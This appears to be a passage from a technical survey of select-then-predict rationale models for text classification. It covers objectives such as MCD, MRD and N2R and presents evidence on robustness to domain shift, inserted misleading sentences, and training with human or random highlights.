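In the brand example, comments on taste tell a reader nothing more about the appearance label once the comments on appearance are known. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* turns this into a criterion called minimum conditional dependence, or MCD. A good rationale leaves nothing useful behind, so the label probabilities given the rationale should equal those given the full text. MCD trains a predictor on both full texts and rationales, and trains the selector to minimise

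$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid Z)\big).$$

It needs no information about particular shortcuts, but it assumes that the label has no influence on the text, as when annotators label a finished text. Liu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the unselected words add no information about the label exactly when the rationale contains every direct cause of the label.

However, MCD is less different from MMI than it seems. Write $X_{-Z}$ for the unselected text. Averaged over reviews, the divergence above equals

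$$I(Y; X_{-Z} \mid Z) = I(Y;X) - I(Y;Z).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every selection, so minimising the left side means maximising $I(Y;Z)$, which is the MMI objective. With perfect predictors and the same length limit, MCD would also keep the smell sentence in the worked example.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the example breaks its assumptions. If annotators set the appearance label by reading only the comments on appearance, smell is related to the label only through those comments, so it can't carry more information about the label than they do. MMI would then choose appearance too. In the brand example, appearance carries 0.53 bits and taste 0.20.

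Beer reviews don't quite match that description. According to Lei and colleagues, the reviewers gave the ratings themselves. The rating and the text both reflect the reviewer's opinion of the beer, and a vague sentence about colour may leave out much of that opinion. A reviewer may also choose a rating first and then write to match it. Comments on smell can therefore add information about the appearance rating that the comments on appearance lack.

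MCD's practical advantage must therefore come from its training. Its predictor also learns from full texts, so it depends less on the selector's early choices. This training helps when the selector creates a correlation with the label. On filtered palate reviews, with a selector pretrained to signal the label with 75% accuracy, MCD reached an F1 of 63.1 against human highlights, compared with 8.8 for the plain model.

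### Treating a shortcut as noise

Most of these methods add a penalty for shortcuts to MMI. In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, Liu and colleagues argue that such a penalty is hard to balance. If it is too weak, shortcuts still attract the selector. If it is too strong, it drowns out the difference between real evidence and noise. Their alternative, maximum remaining discrepancy or MRD, looks only at the text that remains after removing the rationale, and trains the selector to maximise

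$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid X_{-Z})\big).$$

In the brand example, removing the comments on taste changes nothing, because the comments on appearance are still there. MRD therefore gives taste a score of zero, the same as a remark about the bottle. A selector that starts with the bottle could improve under MMI by moving to taste, but under MRD it improves only by moving to appearance. MRD doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut.

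MRD avoids the shortcut only if the real evidence makes the shortcut redundant. If the two sentences in the worked example mismatch a given label independently of each other, together they carry 0.68 bits of information about the label. Removing the smell sentence loses 0.29 bits and removing the appearance sentence loses 0.15, so MRD, too, selects the smell sentence.

A high length limit can also let the shortcut back into the rationale. In the brand example, once the selector has kept the comments on appearance, the remaining comments on taste still carry 0.20 bits of information about the label. Adding them to the rationale improves the MRD score because it makes the remaining text less informative. MMI would not reward adding them, because they add nothing to what the rationale already reveals about the label.

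MRD also trains its predictor on full texts and on unselected words, but never on rationales. Classifying from rationales alone would probably require training another predictor. The reported experiments measure how much the rationales overlap with human highlights, but not accuracy.

### Selecting what the predictor has learned to use

*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different weakness of MMI. If a review says "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much," either half is enough to predict a positive label, so adding the second half after the first does little to improve the MMI objective. In a predictor trained on beer aroma, the loss fell only slowly after about 60% of the highlighted words were included.

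Their method, N2R, trains the selector to maximise the norm, or length, of the final vector the predictor computes from a rationale before the label, without using the loss. A trained network's weights tend to respond strongly to only some directions in its input, so familiar, useful features should produce longer vectors than unfamiliar ones. In the aroma test, the norm kept growing as more highlighted words were added, and grew faster towards the end.

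With rationales of about 15% of the text, N2R raised overlap F1 from 66.5 to 72.7 on beer appearance and from 65.8 to 68.7 on aroma, and it raised accuracy by 4.1 and 5.2 points. Adding the norm to the usual loss raised F1 further, to 75.2 and 71.3.

These results are weak evidence about shortcuts, because the number of training reviews matches the filtered beer data, not the correlated original. N2R needs no information about shortcuts, but it also cannot reject them. If the predictor has learned to use "delicious" to predict the appearance rating, that word should produce a long vector too.

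### Scores on the correlated beer reviews

The MCD and MRD papers both train on the original, correlated reviews. The table gives F1 against human highlights. The score before the slash is for rationales of about 10% of the text, and the score after it is for rationales of about 20%.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model, in the MCD paper | 23.6 / 42.0 | 37.6 / 43.5 | 24.0 / 27.8 |
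| Plain model, in the MRD paper | 60.0 / 73.5 | 43.5 / 67.7 | 52.4 / 47.0 |
| InvRat | 36.2 / 62.8 | 40.1 / 37.5 | 39.5 / 33.5 |
| Inter_RAT | 54.6 / 68.6 | 51.1 / 52.8 | 40.2 / 36.4 |
| MCD | 63.9 / 82.3 | 65.8 / 72.8 | 53.1 / 50.5 |
| MRD | 65.7 / 84.1 | 68.1 / 73.6 | 63.5 / 54.1 |

The two rows for the plain model are hard to reconcile. The MCD paper took its plain-model figures from the Inter_RAT paper, and both comparisons took their InvRat and Inter_RAT figures from there too. With the higher figures in the MRD paper, the plain model beats both InvRat and Inter_RAT in eight of nine cases, counting a third rationale length of 30%. Either the earlier plain model was badly tuned or the set-ups differed, and either way the advantage of InvRat and Inter_RAT on this dataset is in doubt.

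MCD and MRD still beat the stronger plain model in all nine cases, by about 7 and 9 points on average, respectively. Part of that gain is probably unrelated to shortcuts, because MRD's average gain was still about 5 points on hotel reviews, which the MCD paper describes as less affected by correlated aspects.

Another problem with the comparisons to causal rationalization is that at least one of them probably involves models trained on different reviews. The MRD and N2R papers reprint the same BERT results for causal rationalization, but one lists the correlated beer data and the other lists data the size of the filtered set.

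The human highlights are also unevenly split between positive and negative reviews. For the appearance aspect, they cover 923 positive reviews and 13 negative ones, so a selector could fail on nearly every negative review without losing much F1.

Accuracy on ordinary test reviews can't show whether a method avoids a shortcut, because avoiding one may well lower that accuracy. In the worked example, switching from the smell sentence to the appearance sentence lowers it from 90% to 85%, and the benefit appears only for beers whose smell and appearance differ in quality. The MCD paper reports accuracy on ordinary test reviews, where MCD beats FR in four of nine cases and loses in four. Of the papers on InvRat, MCD, MRD and N2R, only the InvRat paper measures accuracy on data where the shortcut has weakened or reversed. The beer data would allow a direct test of the other three methods, by training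 on the correlated reviews and then measuring accuracy on beers that smell good and look bad, or the reverse.

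## Are classifiers that read only selected words more robust?

A selector can only take information away from the predictor, so it improves accuracy on new data only if the words it removes are less reliable there than the words it keeps. In the earlier example of a beer review with one sentence about smell and one about appearance, a full-text classifier predicts the label that smell indicates whenever the two disagree. A model that keeps only the appearance sentence is 85% accurate on the original data, 5 points below the full-text classifier, and does better only on data where smell matches the label less than 85% of the time. If the selector keeps the smell sentence instead, the two models always give the same label.

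Reading the whole text also has an advantage, because one clue can make up for another. Suppose a review contains three independent clues, each right 80% of the time. A majority vote among them is right 89.6% of the time. If one clue becomes no better than chance in a new domain, the vote is still right 80% of the time. A model that keeps only one clue is right 80% of the time if that clue still works and 50% if it doesn't.

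The selector also has to work on the new text. It was trained on one kind of review and may choose words poorly in another.

### Reviews from another domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested this by training HardKuma and FRESH on each of six sets of reviews, then applying each trained model, without retraining, to two of the other sets. The six sets were single sentences from movie reviews (SST), whole movie reviews (IMDB), Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. The Amazon reviews have three labels (negative, neutral and positive) and the others have two.

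HardKuma used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and FRESH used BERT, so each needs its own full-text classifier for comparison. The table gives F1 averaged over the labels and five training runs. The FRESH figures are for rationales chosen by scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and usually worked best.

| Trained on → tested on | Full-text LSTM | HardKuma | Full-text BERT | FRESH |
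|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST → IMDB | 71.9 | 65.7 | 84.3 | 81.8 |
| SST → Yelp | 68.7 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| IMDB → SST | 77.5 | 73.6 | 85.8 | 80.9 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 41.0 | 47.2 | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| Yelp → SST | 80.4 | 72.4 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 84.5 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 78.0 |
| Music → instruments | 54.2 | 53.3 | 61.2 | 58.0 |
| Music → pantry | 55.3 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 59.1 |
| Pantry → music | 50.9 | 51.0 | 59.5 | 57.7 |
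| Pantry → instruments | 55.9 | 57.4 | 64.5 | 63.8 |
| Instruments → music | 54.3 | 53.7 | 61.3 | 60.0 |
| Instruments → pantry | 61.1 | 59.5 | 68.2 | 64.5 |
| **Average on new domains** | 63.0 | 60.8 | 75.3 | 69.9 |
| **Average on the training domains** | 78.0 | 75.4 | 81.7 | 78.8 |

HardKuma trails its full-text counterpart by 2.6 points on the training domains and by 2.2 on new ones. Both models lose about 15 points when the domain changes, so selecting words has little effect on robustness here. The gap for FRESH grows from 2.9 points on the training domains to 5.4 on new ones. Much of that increase comes from the model trained on Yelp and tested on SST. Without that pair, the gap on new domains would be 3.4 points.

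Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that select-then-predict models perform comparably to full-text classifiers on new domains. The difference was not statistically significant in 9 of the 12 pairs for HardKuma, and in 5 of the 12 for FRESH with its better attribution methods. But with only five runs per model, a significance test can easily miss a real difference. They count HardKuma and the LSTM as comparable even when trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, where the scores were 47.2 and 41.0. Select-then-predict models scored higher than full-text classifiers in only 4 of the 24 comparisons, so the study is evidence that dropping most of the words often lowers performance only slightly, but it gives little reason to expect an improvement.

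The models trained on Yelp did worst relative to models that read the full text. Chrysostomou and Aletras suspect that HardKuma learned more that was specific to restaurants because the Yelp training set is so large, at 476,000 reviews. HardKuma also seems to select about as many words on new data as it did on its training data, even when the texts are longer. It kept about 11 words of a Yelp review and about as many of the longer IMDB reviews.

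The words a classifier relies on can depend on its training domain, as attribution on individual reviews shows. For the instrument review "Work great and sound good", classifiers trained on instrument or music reviews put the most weight on "sound good". The classifier trained on pantry reviews, which rarely mention sound, focused on "Work great". A classifier trained on Yelp picked out "behavior" in a sentence calling a film a painfully funny ode to bad behavior, while those trained on movie reviews also relied on "funny". FRESH turns such weights into rationales, so its second classifier may never receive the best evidence.

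FRESH's performance on a new domain depends heavily on the attribution method. When trained on SST and tested on IMDB, FRESH scored 81.8 with scaled attention but 55.0 when it ranked words by multiplying each embedding by its gradient. Chrysostomou and Aletras compared each method's rankings for a classifier trained on the test domain with its rankings for one trained on another domain. The methods whose rankings differed most between the two classifiers gave the best FRESH results. Chrysostomou and Aletras take this difference as a sign that those methods depend less on spurious correlations from training. A simpler explanation is that a method whose rankings hardly depend on the classifier will produce similar rankings for both classifiers and also choose poor rationales.

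### Faithfulness scores that rise with the random baseline

The same study measured how faithful attribution was on new domains, using versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness in which higher scores mean greater faithfulness. In many cases the scores rose, although Chrysostomou and Aletras had expected them to fall. The scores of randomly chosen words also rose.

For a BERT classifier trained on Yelp, scaled attention's lead over random words in sufficiency shrank from 0.09 on Yelp to 0.04 on SST. Its sufficiency rose from 0.32 to 0.45, but that of random words rose more, from 0.23 to 0.41. Comprehensiveness was higher on the new domain in 10 of the 12 pairs for random words, but in only seven for scaled attention. One possible reason is that a classifier's confidence is easier to disturb on unfamiliar text, no matter which words are removed.

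Some methods did no better than choosing words at random. When the classifier trained on instrument reviews was tested on pantry reviews, removing random words gave a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.22 for words chosen by plain attention and 0.25 for those chosen by the attribution method DeepLift. Only scaled attention beat the random baseline everywhere. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on a new domain only if it beats this baseline, and trusting it more when it does so by a larger margin.

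Faithfulness scores also did not predict which attribution method would give FRESH the best rationales. Across the 18 combinations of training and test data, only four of the correlations between these scores and FRESH's F1 were statistically significant. Each correlation was based on only a few methods, so weak relationships would have been hard to detect. With Yelp as training data and SST as test data, both correlations were −0.67, so methods with better faithfulness scores tended to give FRESH worse rationales.

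### Selecting features instead of words

Masks brought a clear gain on new domains in work by Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *IMO*, but most of these masks don't select words. They act on features, the individual entries of the vectors inside a pretrained network. For entry $k$, the mask value is

$$m_k = \begin{cases} r_k & \text{if } |r_k| \ge s_k,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where training sets both the weight $r_k$ and the threshold $s_k$. If the threshold is 0.5, a weight of 0.3 removes the entry from every token's vector in every text, while a weight of 0.8 keeps the entry and multiplies it by 0.8. An extra loss term, $\sum_k \exp(-s_k)$, pushes the thresholds up so that more entries disappear.

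IMO first learns a mask for the top layer, freezes it, and then moves down one layer at a time. It also weights the tokens. With two labels, a token's weight is the product of the top layer's mask and the token's masked vector. The model then classifies the weighted sum of all the token vectors. IMO doesn't have to remove any token completely, so it doesn't produce a rationale in the select-then-predict sense.

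Feng and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on one of four domains (IMDB, Amazon, Yelp and Twitter) and tested them on the other three. The table gives average accuracy over the 12 pairs of training and test domains. All results in the table use the pretrained model BART.

| Version | Accuracy on new domains |
|---|---|
| BART without masks or token weights | 85.91% |
| Token weights only | 88.95% |
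| Feature masks only | 88.52% |
| Full IMO | 91.81% |
| Full IMO, but with a mask on the top layer only | 90.49% |
| Full IMO, but with all masks trained together | 71.93% |

The version with token weights alone is the closest to selecting words with soft gates, and it gained 3 points. Masks trained all at once did far worse than no masks (last row), so the order of training matters a great deal. The gains were also uneven. More than a quarter of the total improvement over the 12 pairs came from IMDB to Twitter, where accuracy rose from 69.59% to 89.58%. IMO also helped classify news topics. When Feng and colleagues trained on headlines and tested on article descriptions, its F1 was 89.40, compared with 80.12 for ordinary BART.

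They also tested whether the features that IMO rejected were less stable than the ones it kept. They inverted the masks, froze the network, and trained a new final layer on the rejected features. On Yelp, the training domain, the rejected features still gave 89.01% accuracy, compared with 95.94% for the kept ones. On the three new domains, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points with the rejected features and 3.8 with the kept ones. With Amazon as the training domain, the average falls were 7.9 and 3.0 points.

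Selection can help only if this is true, although the test favours the kept features because the network had been trained to use them. Feng and colleagues argue that a sparsity penalty removes non-causal features because they add nothing once the model has the causal ones. Like MCD, their argument assumes that the label does not influence the text.

IMO's advantage was largest with little training data. With 1,000 Amazon reviews, IMO averaged 88.22% on the other domains, while BART without it averaged 68.43%. With 3.6 million reviews, the figures were 92.36% and 87.69%. 68% is low for a pretrained model on binary sentiment classification, so a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap at 1,000 reviews. Even so, Feng and colleagues advise using more than 10,000 training examples for consistent results.

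### Adding a misleading sentence

A change of domain alters many things at once. Chen and colleagues made a simpler change by adding one sentence that doesn't affect the correct label. This test should suit select-then-predict models, because a selector is supposed to ignore irrelevant text. None of these models had seen such additions during training.

The added text was a string of random words, a random sentence from Wikipedia, or a sentence written to look like evidence for the wrong answer. For a positive review of a beer's appearance, the misleading sentence might be "The tea looks horrible." For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", it was "Jason Bourne was unmarried." The researchers tested the sentence at both the beginning and the end of the text and averaged the results.

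They tested the information-bottleneck model, SPECTRA and a full-text classifier, all built on BERT, on five datasets. The task in FEVER is to decide whether a passage supports a claim. MultiRC and SQuAD are reading-comprehension tasks, and the other two are beer reviews labelled for appearance and hotel reviews labelled for cleanliness. Random words and Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only about 1 or 2 points for every model. The table shows scores before and after adding the misleading sentence, with F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the rest.

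| Dataset | Full-text classifier | Information bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

On beer reviews, one sentence about tea pushed the full-text classifier below 68.9%, the score from always guessing the more common label, while SPECTRA lost less than 6 points. On hotel reviews, SPECTRA did worse than the full-text classifier and was barely better than a coin toss.

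Chen and colleagues measure robustness by the size of the drop in score, and by that measure both select-then-predict models did better than the full-text classifier on four of the five datasets. The scores after the addition are less favourable to them. On SQuAD, the full-text classifier lost the most but still scored higher than both. On MultiRC, all three scored within a point of each other, because the select-then-predict models had started lower. On FEVER, SPECTRA scored slightly below the full-text classifier, and the information-bottleneck model scored almost 5 points above it. Both select-then-predict models scored clearly higher than the full-text classifier only on beer reviews.

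### Why "dirty" fooled the hotel selector

To explain the hotel result, Chen and colleagues added sentences such as "My car is dirty" to the hotel reviews and counted how often the information-bottleneck model's selector kept the adjective. It kept "dirty" or "clean" 98.5% of the time and "old" or "new" 50% of the time. In beer reviews with a similar sentence about tea, the selector kept "horrible" or "fabulous" 20.5% of the time.

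A selector for judging a hotel's cleanliness should select words like "dirty" and "clean". The hotel selector had learned to do this, but it selected them whether or not they described the hotel. In beer reviews, people usually describe appearance with words about colour, clarity and foam, so a general word like "horrible" may be less useful to the selector.

Selection can make such a mistake more harmful. The predictor may receive "dirty" as one of only a few words in a short rationale, rather than alongside everything else the guest wrote. Accuracy can also drop sharply when the selector ignores most of the added sentence. On hotel reviews, the information-bottleneck model's accuracy fell by almost 35 points even though it kept on average only 18.4% of the added tokens, about what it would keep if it chose only the adjective from a five-token sentence.

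The researchers looked more closely at FEVER, with the misleading sentence at the start of the passage. The next table groups the information-bottleneck model's rationales by what the selector kept.

| What the selector kept | Share of examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The human-highlighted evidence but not the misleading sentence | 32% | 91.1% |
| Both | 34% | 83.3% |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7% |
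| The misleading sentence but not the evidence | 22% | 73.6% |

Predictions are clearly better when the selector keeps the evidence and skips the misleading sentence. But the examples in each group differ, and passages whose evidence is hard to find may also be hard to classify. The selector kept the misleading sentence in more than half of cases.

Position mattered even more on SQuAD, where the information-bottleneck model's F1 fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the added sentence came last and to 40.9 when it came first. Averaging over the two positions hides this difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to favour certain positions, as full-text classifiers also do.

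### Why human highlights didn't help

Training the selector on human highlights made the drops larger. The information-bottleneck model lost 8.8 points instead of 5.2 on FEVER, 5.0 instead of 1.8 on MultiRC, and 30.0 instead of 20.6 on SQuAD. (SQuAD has no human highlights, so the researchers used the sentence containing the answer.) However, the highlights had also raised scores on unaltered text, and the misleading sentence erased that gain. With the sentence added, the models trained with and without highlights scored about the same, at 81.4 and 82.6 on FEVER, 63.7 and 63.6 on MultiRC, and 56.5 each on SQuAD.

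On MultiRC, highlights raised the selector's overlap with human evidence from 15.8 to 36.1, but also raised the share of misleading sentences it kept from 35.8% to 58.7%. This is probably because the evidence for a question often repeats words from the question. A selector that has learned to look for this resemblance will also find it in the misleading sentence, which the researchers built by altering the question and its answer.

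### Teaching the selector what to skip

Chen and colleagues then trained the selector to leave out irrelevant text by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalising the selector for keeping them. This method doesn't require knowing in advance what misleading sentences will look like. The scores below are for FEVER with the misleading sentence added.

| Model | Ordinary training | With random sentences to skip |
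|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | 82.6% | 87.0% |
| Information bottleneck with human highlights | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| Full-text classifier that also learns to mark human highlights | 77.1% | 78.7% |

The information-bottleneck model became nearly as accurate on the altered text as on unaltered text. Its selector kept the misleading sentence in about 9% of cases, down from 56%. The full-text classifier gained much less because it can mark a sentence as irrelevant and still use it to predict. This comparison is some of the best evidence that withholding words from the predictor can help. On MultiRC the gains were smaller, about 2 points for the select-then-predict models and 1 for the full-text classifier.

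Random sentences were enough, which is surprising because they look nothing like the question. Perhaps the selector learned to spot text that doesn't fit the passage around it, such as a remark about Jason Bourne in a biography of Jennifer Lopez. If so, a misleading sentence that fits its surroundings would be harder to exclude.

In *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) created misleading sentences by a similar procedure, inserted them at random positions in the training texts, and trained selectors to drop them and keep everything else. They also trained full-text classifiers on the same altered texts, which shows how much of the gain comes from the training examples alone. These are the scores with the misleading sentence present.

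| Task and network | Ordinary full-text classifier | Full-text classifier trained on altered texts | Selector trained to drop the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC, BERT | 62.6 | 61.6 | 66.2 |
| MultiRC, RoBERTa | 76.5 | 82.9 | 85.1 |
| FEVER, BERT | 78.9 | 84.8 | 87.7 |
| FEVER, RoBERTa | 83.0 | 92.7 | 93.4 |
| SQuAD, BERT | 62.8 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| SQuAD, RoBERTa | 81.0 | 90.4 | 91.4 |

The selector improved on the ordinary classifier by about 10 points on average. Training a full-text classifier on the altered texts produced 8 of those points, and selection added another 2.4. The gain from selection was consistent across all six cases, but smaller with RoBERTa, the stronger network, than with BERT.

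These selectors hardly produce rationales, because they keep 96% to nearly 100% of the ordinary text. They remove only what is known to be unreliable, so they lose little accuracy on unaltered text, but a reader learns almost nothing about which of the remaining words mattered. Selectors trained on human highlights, without any altered texts, kept only 8% to 18% of the ordinary tokens but 60% to 92% of the misleading ones. On FEVER with BERT, the resulting accuracy was 76.7%, slightly below the ordinary full-text classifier's.

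Both methods rely on knowing which sentences are irrelevant, which is possible because someone inserted them. The original beer reviews have no labels showing that a word like "delicious" should be skipped.

### The same label from different words

In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) found that adding text to an input could substantially change the rationale without changing the predicted label. They tested five select-then-predict models, including the information-bottleneck model, SPECTRA and FR, on five datasets. With this text added, the models tended to select less of the evidence people had highlighted and more meaningless words, sometimes including the added text itself. In some beer reviews, the models switched to selecting punctuation or comments on aspects other than appearance.

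Neither replacing a recurrent network with BERT nor training on human highlights prevented this. Training a model to keep its predictions stable when the text is altered didn't make its rationales reliably stable either. The test was demanding because the researchers had full access to the models when they searched for text to add. The same text had a weaker effect on models they hadn't used in the search.

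The predictor still received only the selected words, so the unselected words could not affect its prediction. Either enough real evidence remained in the rationale, or the predictor could reach the right answer from words unrelated to the beer. The second possibility resembles degeneration, which *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* found to be more severe in select-then-predict models built on pretrained networks. Accuracy on altered text therefore can't show on its own that a selector has found the right evidence.

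### What later work has tested

The two 2022 studies, by Chrysostomou and Aletras and by Chen and colleagues, are still the main direct evidence on whether select-then-predict classifiers are more robust. No comparable test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced them. Recent papers on these models, such as those by Dai and Goebel and by Liu and colleagues, mostly measure accuracy or overlap with human highlights on reviews from the same sources as the training data.

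*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) used human rationales to guide the attention of classifiers that still read the whole text. On an argument-mining task, BERT improved more in unfamiliar domains than in familiar ones, but the other models improved little or not at all.

*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) shows that leaving text out can hurt performance. The task was to identify from a pathology report where a cancer began. Classifiers trained on full reports did best, and those trained only on passages marked by people, about 4% of the text, did worst. Even training on reports with those passages removed worked better than training on the passages alone. The researchers apparently tested all the classifiers on full reports, so those trained on short passages also had to handle an unfamiliar kind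 of input. A select-then-predict model would not have that disadvantage.

Irrelevant text remains a problem for newer models that read everything. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied five openly available language models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a sentence such as "Computers are useful" before a question about Germany's capital lowered the models' support for "Berlin", even though the sentence offered no competing answer. A small set of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, contributed to this effect. Blocking about ten heads per model from reading the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks, while largely preserving the benefit of helpful context. This method removes no words, and the rest of the network can still read the added text.

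## Does outside guidance on which words matter improve generalisation?

Ordinary training texts contain no inserted sentences for a selector to learn to skip, but outside guidance can take two other forms. People can highlight the evidence for each label, or a person or program can list words and patterns to distrust. Most of the methods below use this guidance only during training, and their finished classifiers take the whole text as input.

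### How highlights enter the loss

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, write the loss for training with highlights as

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Phi(\hat{r}, r).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. In the second, $r$ has a 1 for every highlighted token and a 0 for every other token, and $\hat{r}$ holds the model's own importance score for each token. $\Phi$ measures how far $r$ and $\hat{r}$ disagree, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that disagreement. The scores can be attention weights, each embedding multiplied by its gradient, or the output of a separate part trained to produce them. A selector's choices can also serve as the scores, though Chen and colleagues' models trained this way lost more accuracy than others when misleading sentences appeared.

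Attention weights sum to 1, so a person's highlights, recorded as a list of zeros and ones, must be converted to a distribution that also sums to 1 before the two are compared. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a softmax. If a person highlights "hate" in "I hate this movie", the target is 0.475 for "hate" and 0.175 for each of the other words. A model that spreads its attention evenly, at 0.25 per word, has a mean absolute error of 0.113, which the model is trained to reduce.

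In long texts, this target only slightly favours the highlighted tokens. The movie reviews in their study average 489 tokens, of which people highlighted 33. At these averages, the softmax target puts about 16% of the attention on the highlighted tokens, compared with 7% if attention were even. Other researchers divide the zeros and ones by their sum, which puts all the attention on the highlighted tokens.

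### Which choices mattered in ER-Test

Joshi and colleagues trained BigBird, a pretrained model that can process long texts, on SST and tested it on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and a set of long movie reviews. Their second task was natural language inference, which means classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For this they trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI, which covers other kinds of text. The table gives accuracy for reviews and F1 for inference, averaged over three runs.

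| Importance scores and measure of disagreement | SST (training domain) | Amazon | Yelp | Long movie reviews | e-SNLI (training domain) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Gradient, order | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
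| Separately learned scores, absolute error | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 44.2 |

Highlights did not significantly improve results on the training domains. On new data, the results depended heavily on the choices in the left-hand column. Absolute error was the most consistent measure for reviews, while no single measure was best for inference. The order measure only requires every highlighted token to score above every token that isn't highlighted. With gradient scores, it gave the best result on MNLI but did worse than training without highlights on all three sets of new reviews.

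Separately learned scores did worst overall. Joshi and colleagues suspect this is because they hadn't trained those scores to be faithful. If the part that produces the scores can match the highlights by itself, training may barely change the classifier.

Highlights also helped on slightly altered reviews. People had edited IMDB reviews to change their meaning, and Joshi and colleagues measured how often a model classified an original review and all its edited versions correctly. This share rose from 73.9% without highlights to 81.5% with highlights, using gradient scores and absolute error.

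Highlighting every text may be unnecessary. When the researchers replaced the highlights with general lists of sentiment words, the same model reached 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on long movie reviews, almost the same as with individual highlights. The lists were less useful in artificial tests of specific abilities, such as handling typos and negation. In those tests, only one of the models trained with the lists failed less often on average than the model without highlights.

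Accuracy on long movie reviews did not rise steadily with the number of highlighted training texts. It was 92.4% with highlights on a random 5% of the texts, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with half and 95.5% with all of them. The highest accuracy, 96.5%, came from highlighting the 5% of texts where an ordinary classifier gave its top words the lowest importance scores. If highlights worked mainly by teaching a model which words matter, accuracy should rise more steadily as their number grows. But the pattern could be chance, because single runs varied a lot (the model without highlights had a standard deviation of 6.8 points on these reviews).

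Joshi and colleagues also timed crowd workers and concluded that an hour of highlighting improves accuracy on new data more than an hour of labelling further texts. Zaidan and colleagues found that highlighting is slower than labelling, so each highlighted text would have to help more than each newly labelled one.

### Random highlights often work as well

ER-Test compared training with and without highlights, so it leaves open whether the choice of highlighted words matters. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this by giving some models random highlights. For each text, they randomly picked as many tokens as people had marked, avoiding the marked ones where possible. They trained BERT and a newer model, DeBERTa, on movie reviews, SST, hate speech and comments for or against a topic, using training sets that ranged from 100 texts to the full data.

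Human highlights helped most when training data were scarce, but random ones often helped about as much. With 500 movie reviews for training, BERT's F1 on Yelp was 0.53 without an added loss. Adding a loss that used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure disagreement with the highlights raised F1 to 0.80 for human highlights and 0.78 for random ones. With all 1,472 reviews, the three scores were 0.79, 0.80 and 0.80. Part of the gain at 500 reviews probably reflects an unstable baseline, since the F1 of BERT without the added loss had a standard deviation of 0.16 over three runs even on movie reviews.

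Herrewijnen and colleagues think the added loss acts as noise that prevents overfitting. To check this, they shuffled the labels so that a model could only memorise them. Ordinary BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps, but the models with an added loss did not. Their loss curves looked similar for human and random highlights. But encouraging even attention across all tokens brought little improvement, so not every change to the attention weights has this effect.

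This weakens ER-Test's case for human highlights. Its gains on new data may be real but have little to do with the words people chose. However, Herrewijnen and colleagues used different pretrained models and regularised only attention, whereas ER-Test's best inference results came from gradients.

### Highlights against a planted shortcut

Human highlights had a clearer advantage when the training data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 movie reviews and changed the punctuation in some of them, ending sentences with exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. They then tested on unaltered reviews and on reviews with the marks swapped. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over three runs, for squared error with BERT and absolute error with DeBERTa.

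| Model and highlights | 25% altered: swapped marks | 25% altered: ordinary reviews | 75% altered: swapped marks | 75% altered: ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| BERT, random | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| BERT, human | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa, none | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| DeBERTa, random | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| DeBERTa, human | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

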